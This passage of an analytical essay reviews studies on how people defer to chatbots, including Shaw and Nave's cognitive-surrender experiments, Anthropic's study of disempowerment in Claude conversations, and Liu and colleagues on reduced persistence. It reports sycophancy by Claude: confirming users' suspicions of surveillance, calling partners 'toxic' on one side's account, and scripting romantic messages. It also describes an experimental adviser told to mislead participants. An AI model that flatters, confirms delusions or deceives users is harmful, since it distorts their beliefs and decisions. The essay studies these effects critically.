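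Both rates cover only cases where someone opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, people opened it for 52.8% of the problems on which it was wrong, so they followed its error on 42% of all such problems (0.528 × 0.798).

Even that overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. If it affected only the 52.8% of people who opened it, their accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points, which is still a large effect for a few lines of text. So out of 100 people who opened the chatbot when it was wrong, about 80 gave its answer, but only about 27 of them would otherwise have solved the problem.

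### System 3, surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave interpret these results by extending a well-known theory. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman distinguish System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball problem, System 1 produces the answer of ten cents and System 2 checks it. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by AI software that responds to the user.

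In Shaw and Nave's account, a person who offloads a task still uses System 2, for instance to compare the chatbot's answer with her own before deciding, whereas System 2 never starts when she surrenders. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person passes the question to the AI system before thinking about it at all.

The experiments measured this distinction only indirectly. Shaw and Nave counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem as offloading. But a participant might work out ten cents herself, ask the chatbot to confirm it and find that it agrees. She would count as having surrendered even though she had solved the problem herself and checked her answer. The count also leaves out cases where the chatbot was right, because careful and careless users mostly gave the same answer in those cases. The share of people who stopped thinking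 could therefore be well below 73%.

The need for a third system is also debatable. Systems 1 and 2 are ways of thinking, while System 3 is a source of answers, like an encyclopedia or a clever friend. Researchers already use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated aids. Shaw and Nave argue that surrender is broader, because the user gives up deliberation as a whole instead of making a particular error. They may be right, but a simpler theory, that people take advice from sources they trust, also predicts that users' accuracy will rise and fall with the chatbot's.

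### When using the chatbot pays

Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is not inherently irrational. Their first experiment makes it possible to calculate how reliable a chatbot has to be. If it is right with probability p, people who have access to it will on average get this share of the problems right:

p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

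Access pays when this is more than the 45.8% that people managed alone:

p > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 = 36.2%

The threshold is 37.5% when the figures are rounded to 46, 71 and 31. It applies to having the chatbot available, since participants opened it for only about half of the problems. Opening it for every problem would roughly double both the gains and the losses, so the threshold would hardly change.

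Current chatbots are right far more often than that on problems like these. The participants also didn't know about the hidden instructions, and anyone who had found ChatGPT reliable before had good reason to trust it. On this evidence, it was reasonable to ask the chatbot.

Copying the chatbot's answer without checking it is harder to defend. The calculation compares having a chatbot with not having one, but people can also check its answers. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds, and someone who checked every time could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss. Checking a drug dose or a point of law is harder, so the case for trusting a reliable source is stronger there.

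The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In the third experiment, it was 31% for participants without rewards or feedback, and 53% for those who had both. The second group did well enough alone that a chatbot with 50% accuracy didn't help them. Their accuracy was 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it. Both thresholds are rough estimates, because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot.

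### What the calculation leaves out

People can take an AI's reliability into account only if they know how reliable it is, and they may be poor at judging that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five science and logic questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some versions of the experiment also included an adviser that was right half the time. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

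In one experiment, the last question for each of 420 students was one they had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of. Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation accepted the adviser's wrong answer 67% of the time if the adviser had been reliable and 21% of the time if it had been unreliable. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% for the reliable adviser and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback used questions that people were unsure about, and about 90% accepted the adviser's answer regardless of its record.

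People often ask chatbots about things they can't check, or can check only months later, so they may use one for a long time without learning how reliable it is. They can also recognise bad advice without knowing the reason for it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser had instructions to mislead people, but those who had learned that it was usually wrong thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely.

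The break-even calculation also treats a point of accuracy lost as equal to a point gained. Making every error equally expensive wouldn't move the threshold, because the option with fewer errors would still be cheaper. But an error that comes from a chatbot may do more damage than one's own if the person is more confident and less likely to look again. If accuracy lost to a wrong chatbot matters three times as much as accuracy gained from a right one, the threshold becomes:

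p > (3 × 14.3) / (25.2 + 3 × 14.3) = 63%

The consequences of a wrong answer matter more when people can decline to answer, an option the calculation leaves out. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

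Three of these experiments included groups who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". In one of these experiments, people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and declined 41%, while people with AI answered 16% correctly and declined 8%. These figures imply average losses of about half a cent per question without AI and about six cents with it.

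The calculation also applies to one person at a time, although many people may rely on the same chatbot. Suppose that eleven people vote on an answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right 75% of the time. If all eleven instead follow one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, all eleven make the same mistake, and nobody is left to point it out. The group's decision may also affect people who never consulted the chatbot.

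Finally, the calculation leaves out lost practice. Each experiment ended after a single session, so none of them can show whether people later reason worse without the chatbot. If regular use did weaken unaided reasoning, the threshold would probably fall, because people would have less to lose by relying on the chatbot. By this calculation, relying on it would then be justified more often, even though that reliance had caused the decline.

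### Trick questions, small stakes and persuasive people

Shaw and Nave used questions designed to fool people, and the chatbot gave the wrong answers that those questions invite. A chatbot that made odder mistakes might have misled fewer people. But the film questions have no built-in trap, and without rewards, people who had AI answered 9% of them correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people abandoned correct answers they had been almost certain of.

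Marcoccia and colleagues also say that their design rules out sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This is only partly convincing, because participants who didn't know the advice was wrong had the same reason to trust the chatbot as before, even though wrong advice removes the benefit of doing so. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

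The stakes in all these experiments were small. Someone who stands to lose ten cents may decide that a film question isn't worth any effort, but might behave differently when choosing a cancer treatment. The results partly support this objection. Payments in the film experiments raised correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16% in one case and from 7% to 14% in another, and led people to ask for advice less often when asking was optional. Participants could evidently use their own judgment when they had a reason to. But small payments closed little of the gap, and many everyday questions to chatbots also have low stakes.

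People also believe confident humans, so the effect may not be specific to chatbots. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a human adviser and others GPT-5, with the same instructions to persuade. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 65% of the time with a human and 83% with the AI system. The human advisers were other participants, who wrote much shorter messages and often had to argue for an answer they had rejected themselves. A doctor or a teacher might have matched the AI system. The humans were about twice as successful when arguing for the truth (65%) as for a falsehood (33%). The gap was smaller for the AI system (78% and 63%), but the experiment was too small to confirm that the two gaps differ.

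Both later papers support the finding that people often accept wrong answers from AI systems, but neither repeats Shaw and Nave's experiments or tests the System 3 theory.

### Who resisted

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) resisted wrong answers more often, as did people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. But in the second experiment, neither trait clearly predicted who would reject a wrong answer once they had opened the chatbot.

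In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without one. These participants trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking more than the regular users, but the two groups' intelligence scores were almost the same.

These differences matter for interpreting surveys. Michael Gerlich's 2025 paper *AI Tools in Society*, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, links heavier use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. This evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that the tools caused the weaker thinking. People who dislike effortful thinking may use the tools more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, such people opened the chatbot more often.

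## Claude users who hand over personal decisions

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no correct answer, unlike the bat-and-ball problem. Whether to leave a partner, or what to write to an estranged brother, depends on what the person cares about. Researchers can still study how much of the decision the person keeps, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did for about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have, but also meant the company was studying its own product.

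### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Sharma and colleagues use the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could distort her value judgment if she knows about the species but is pressured, without noticing, into putting economic needs first. It could distort her action if she wants to protect the forest but, short of time, has the chatbot draft her public comment and sends one that doesn't express her position.

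In the last case, she could still have written the comment herself. But the definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can do, so losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill and nothing else of importance. On this account, a lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what she values or act on those values. Deference isn't disempowering in itself either, since children reasonably defer to their parents and patients to their doctors.

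The definition is hard to apply because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. The second category is especially difficult, since people also change their values when they hear a good argument. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes, so a high rating does not show that harm occurred. They reason that a doctor has this potential too, because she controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how he understands his illness, but whether she disempowers him depends on how she uses that position.

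### How the researchers classified the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations, using an Anthropic tool called Clio. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and kept 110,233, about 7%. It removed conversations that had negligible relevance, such as purely technical requests, or in which the user had malicious aims.

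A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic might be mild, and confirming a delusion might be severe. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" is a mild case, and one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life is a severe case. The office worker's single message to her sister would probably count as mild at most. Finally, Opus summarised what happened in each conversation, and software grouped similar summaries so that a model could describe each group. The phrases in these descriptions illustrate what users said but are not exact quotations.

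To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of them and came within one step in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-step scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe".

The check is also too small to show whether the rarest ratings are accurate. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, which is 0.076% of all conversations and roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If it wrongly rated 1% of the conversations that passed as severe, errors could account for the entire figure, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Screening errors would make the figure too low. In a separate test, the screening removed about 12% of the conversations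 that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How often it happens, and to whom

*Who's in Charge?* and Anthropic's own summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), give these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
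| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. The definitions may partly explain this, because a user who hands over every decision about one relationship but no others may not count as a severe case.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs, though only 0.076%, amounts to 76,000 conversations daily. The rates for value judgments and actions give about 48,000 and 17,000, though some conversations may fall into more than one group. These figures assume that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which may not be true. They also count conversations, not people, so the 76,000 could come from 76,000 people having one bad day each, or from a much smaller group who come back every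 day and whose distortions build up. The researchers examined each conversation on its own, so they can't tell which.

Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and almost never raised concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. An average over all uses of Claude is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks it about her marriage.

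Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it for daily life in about 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which the user treats the chatbot as a superior, in about 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was more common where these factors were stronger. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief or against her own values were also more common, especially with attachment and authority projection.

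These links may look stronger than they are, because the same model rated both sides of each link from the same transcript, and a dramatic conversation could score highly on every measure. Opus also made mistakes, such as counting some users who told the chatbot to call them "Master" as submitting to its authority.

### Messages sent word for word

When people handed over actions to Claude, they most often asked for complete scripts. In one group of conversations, users got Claude's help with romantic exchanges with other people over 50 to 100 or more turns. Claude supplied the exact wording and the emojis, told users to wait three or four hours before sending, and estimated their chances. Users sent the text with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to say next. This looks like cognitive surrender, although a transcript doesn't show how much a user thought before typing.

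Users asked for this help, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment while Claude obliged. Users also brought the suspicions themselves, for example that colleagues or the police were watching them, and Claude confirmed them. This sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was the most common way Claude influenced beliefs. Such conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation, while conversations about values and actions more often stayed at the same level.

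The effects can reach people who never consulted the chatbot. In the conversations about value judgments, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and some users decided to end relationships on that basis. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which talking to a sycophantic AI system made people less willing to repair a conflict. The experiment supports the idea that the chatbot's agreement can cause some of the damage to relationships.

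Some users later regretted messages they had sent with Claude's help. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and then said things like "it wasn't me". But people also regret messages they write alone, and the study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude's messages led to more regret.

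Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%, or about 720 conversations. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues describe in this group still held the belief and expressed no regret. Regret is therefore a poor sign of this kind of harm, because people have to stop believing something before they can regret having believed it. The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgments, perhaps for the same reason. They think all these figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot.

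None of this shows how people change over months. According to the description of the romantic scripts, users weren't developing their own ability to communicate, but a single transcript can't show what they could do without Claude, and some may have written their own messages the next day.

### How training on approval could reward dependence

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds, had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just because users rate some subjects more highly than others.

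Approval fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on a judgment that wasn't their own, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

These ratings matter because developers train chatbots partly on human feedback, typically through a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her. One reply says that he is and drafts a message ending the relationship. Another asks what happened and what she wants. If people in her position tend to prefer the first reply, the preference model learns to score verdicts higher, and the chatbot gives more of them. She then has less reason to work out her own view and more reason to return for the next message. If she regrets the break-up a month later, the data will already include her approval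 but probably not her regret.

A slight preference can have a large effect. In a standard preference model, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. If people choose the verdict 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the chatbot can do is:

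new odds of a verdict = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Suppose the chatbot originally gave verdicts half the time and β is 0.1. The new odds of a verdict are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so it now gives verdicts 88% of the time, although 45% of people preferred the alternative. The inputs are invented, and a stronger penalty would make the change smaller.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a real preference model had this bias. They chose 360 prompts they expected to draw out disempowering replies, such as a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the reply it rated highest from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same as the sets grew, whereas a bias towards dependence would have raised it. The model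 sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available, but overall it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

The score gap in this test was close to zero, which is reassuring about one model but also means that this kind of training would do little to remove the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the grading was noisy. Two replies with identical advice could get different grades because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Approval also isn't the only influence on how a chatbot behaves, because developers use other training material, including text based on written principles. The idea that training on approval has made people more dependent remains a hypothesis.

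### Whether it is becoming more common

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for several months, so the releases alone probably don't explain it. People also discussed personal subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

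Users may have grown more comfortable asking Claude for personal advice, which would fit the idea of gradual steering, but the increase could also come from changes in who rates conversations and why. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 4%, have disempowerment potential. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and 300 conversations rated for bad answers drop out, the same 40 become 5.7% of the total, even if people seek advice just as before. Sharma and colleagues can't say which explanation is right. People who rate conversations also differ from other users and may do so mostly when a conversation is unusually good or bad, so the trend may not hold for Claude's users in general.

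### What the developers' rules say

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, describing the character and behaviour it wants the chatbot to have. *Claude's Constitution* says that it plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains that, under the constitution, good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. In July 2026, the company introduced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude.

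OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The revised version is organised around five values, one of which is human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

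In its new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It also warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, because that would replace her judgment with its own. One of its examples is an angry email that the user might later regret. The chatbot can raise that possibility and help her think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will change her mind as a decision she has already made.

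That seems a reasonable answer to the regretted messages in Anthropic's data, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. Someone who asks for her fortieth script of the week may find a question about her values useful, or she may find it patronising and switch to another chatbot. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

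### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand over decisions on purpose. In an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand some authority to AI systems that far surpass human intelligence. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide less well.

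Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI system governing society and one completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free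 will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is useful and makes his positions easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, but it doesn't cover what Claude's users were doing. A chatbot can write a break-up message from start to finish, and that message can also settle a question about how someone wants to live. People who favour handing over decisions often cite self-driving cars, where crash statistics can show whether the software drives better than a person. No such statistic exists for whether to leave a partner, because a good outcome depends partly on the values of the person deciding.

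The argument was mostly about future systems and deliberate policy. Some of Claude's users already hand over many decisions without any policy of doing so. In Anthropic's data, they usually do this because it is easy and feels helpful.

### Whether written rules reduce dependence

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control and agency without substantially changing what they build. Every developer's written rules, including Anthropic's, are open to the same challenge, because no published test seems to show that such rules make people less dependent on a chatbot.

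The closest evidence is Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance. Among about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, Claude was sycophantic in 9%, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was sycophantic more often when users objected to its first answer. To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution.

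Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to the new training data.

Even if the constitution did cause the improvement, reducing sycophancy does not necessarily reduce dependence. A chatbot could tell a user frankly that she is wrong about her boyfriend and still write every message she sends him. Users might rely on it more if they came to trust its honesty. Anthropic says that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

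A company could test the rules directly by giving a random group of users a version trained to protect their agency, then comparing how often they and other users handed over personal decisions after several months. Long trials with chatbots are possible, as Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, though neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

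## Giving up sooner after AI help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, first released in April 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues tested what people do after losing access to a chatbot, which the transcripts of Claude's users can't show. Their three randomised experiments, with 1,222 American adults, are the most direct test so far of whether AI help makes people less likely to keep working on a difficult task instead of skipping or abandoning it. In all three, people who had lost the chatbot solved fewer problems than people who never had it. The evidence that they also gave up sooner is less consistent.

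### Taking the chatbot away

In the first experiment, 354 people worked online through 15 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and progressing to problems with three steps. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group worked alone. Participants in both groups saw the right answer after entering a wrong one.

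After the twelfth problem, the chatbot was removed, and both groups worked on the same three test problems without help. The AI group knew from the instructions that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

Every problem also had a "skip" button. Participants received $2.60 however many problems they solved, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a skip as a deliberate decision not to try, independent of ability. This slightly overstates the case, since people also skip problems they don't know how to solve.

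| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions | Reading |
| Excluded from AI group | 6 of 191 | 41 of 349 | 19 of 104 |
| Excluded from control group | 41 of 163 | 41 of 318 | 14 of 97 |
| Test problems solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved, control group | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
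| Test problems skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

### The people missing from the first experiment

The first experiment had the largest gap in scores but also a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who couldn't add fractions could still pass in the AI group by copying answers, but not in the control group. The control group lost a quarter of its members, presumably the weakest or least motivated, while similar people stayed in the AI group.

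By a rough calculation, the exclusions alone could explain nearly all of the first result. Random assignment should have put about the same share of such people in each group, so about 42 of the 185 people left in the AI group would probably have been excluded if they had worked alone. Suppose the chatbot had no effect on the other 143, and they solved 73% of the test problems and skipped 11%, as the control group did. The AI group would still average 57% solved and 20% skipped if the 42 solved about 3% of the test problems and skipped half. People who can't solve three fraction problems out of 12 might well do that badly.

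Even so, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* highlights this experiment and reports that the AI group solved about 20% fewer problems and gave up on twice as many. The headline also overstates the evidence, because nobody measured participants' brains.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the flaw. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded only those who failed the attention check or solved none of the three. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap in test problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to six but was still statistically significant. It also remained among people who solved all three pretest problems (78% in the AI group against 85% in the control group). The difference in skipping, 10% in the AI group against 7% in the control group,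 was no longer statistically significant. For fractions, there is fair evidence that people did worse after AI help but only weak evidence that they gave up more.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Participants read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more unaided. The researchers also counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

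This experiment has the clearest result on persistence, but it rests on a small number of skipped questions. The AI group skipped about 20 of its 255 test questions and the control group about three of 249, so a dozen impatient people could account for most of the difference. It is also puzzling that the AI group did worse after losing the chatbot, since the chatbot had given it no advantage during practice, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

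### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. On the test, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

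Participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who copied answers may already have been less interested in fractions or in the study, so we can't conclude that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The three groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was three easy problems, which can't show much about how someone will behave when the work gets harder.

The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. The chatbot can hardly have caused that 12-point advantage, which probably reflects the kind of person who turns down offered answers. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group, so differences between the people in each group could be large enough to explain that gap too.

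Li, Bianchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in two board games, Connect Four and Othello (*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, 2026). Players solved one position with a chatbot's help and then similar ones alone. Those who explained their own thinking to the chatbot tended to do better later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). These players also chose how to use the chatbot, and Li and colleagues describe the results as associations, not effects.

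*Designing Against Deskilling* comes closer to testing cause. It gave a random half of its chatbot users feedback after each fraction problem on how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. These users asked for complete answers less often and did somewhat better on a later test without AI. That fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but the feedback also prompted people to think about their own understanding, which could have helped directly.

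### Why people might do worse or give up

Liu and colleagues propose that AI changes how much effort people expect a problem to take. After a chatbot has solved a dozen problems in seconds, working by hand for a few minutes may feel like much more trouble than before. Each request for help would then make the next one more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

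Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments measured neither expectations nor self-knowledge. A related measure gives the first idea little support. After the unaided test in *Designing Against Deskilling*, people rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot averaged 7.8 and those who had practised alone averaged 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

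A simpler explanation is that the AI group had less practice. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice, and the control group had just done 11 or 12. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was a repeat of a practice problem, and another included the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. People in the control group had worked it out themselves or seen the correct solution after a mistake. Someone who copied the chatbot's answer may barely have looked at the problem.

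On this account, the AI group missed a chance to improve rather than losing ability. Liu and colleagues describe a decline among people who asked for answers, because they scored 10 percentage points lower on the test than on the pretest. But each pretest problem had one step, while two of the three test problems had more, so the test was harder and the lower score doesn't show that anyone became worse at fractions.

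Lack of practice could also explain some of the skipping, since more problems look hopeless to someone who hasn't practised. It explains the reading results less well, because answering five questions can't improve an adult's reading much. The questions may, however, have made the control group more familiar with the format.

Another possible explanation is that people who have just lost a convenient tool are too annoyed to try. In the second and third experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar, which had shown worked solutions to the pretest or tips for reading, so the change in the page's layout is unlikely to have caused the difference. But annoyance still could have, because losing a list of tips is less annoying than losing a tool that gives you the answers.

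Low stakes alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same fixed pay. But low stakes could strengthen the other causes. When nothing depends on the answer, a little irritation or extra effort may be enough to make someone press "skip".

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in an experiment that paid for correct answers. The 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some of them could have software reveal an object's position in exchange for a fraction of a point, which was smaller for some groups than others. In a final round without help, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered help for the smaller deduction averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had help.

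These people were slower, but they kept working until their accuracy matched everyone else's. That looks more like missed practice than lost persistence. The study was small, though, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

Missed practice is the best-supported explanation for the lower scores. None of the four has strong support as an explanation for the extra skipping.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

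Researchers could test the practice explanation by adding a group that reads a magazine for the first ten minutes. If this group then did as badly on fractions as the AI group, missed practice would be enough to explain the AI group's lower scores.

To measure persistence separately from skill, the researchers could give everyone word puzzles after the fraction problems, including some that secretly have no solution, and time how long each person keeps trying. Practice with fractions gives no advantage on the unsolvable puzzles, so if the AI group still gave up sooner, the likely causes would be changed expectations or annoyance.

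Testing a random half of the participants the next day would help separate those two, since the annoyance should have passed by then. Paying a separately drawn random half for correct answers would show whether people still give up when doing so could cost them money.

Experiments should also randomly assign how the chatbot behaves. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, places the experiments by Liu and colleagues among those that randomised access to AI but let people choose how to use it. Fan proposes assigning people to systems that provide answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt. Comparing the answer and hint groups would show whether hints are safer, although people can still use a hint passively.

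### Whether the effect lasts

Each of the three experiments took about 15 minutes, and the test began as soon as the chatbot disappeared. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or build up with daily use. But an Agence France-Presse report, published in the South China Morning Post as *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), said that AI use worsened people's results and made them less willing to keep trying "in the long run".

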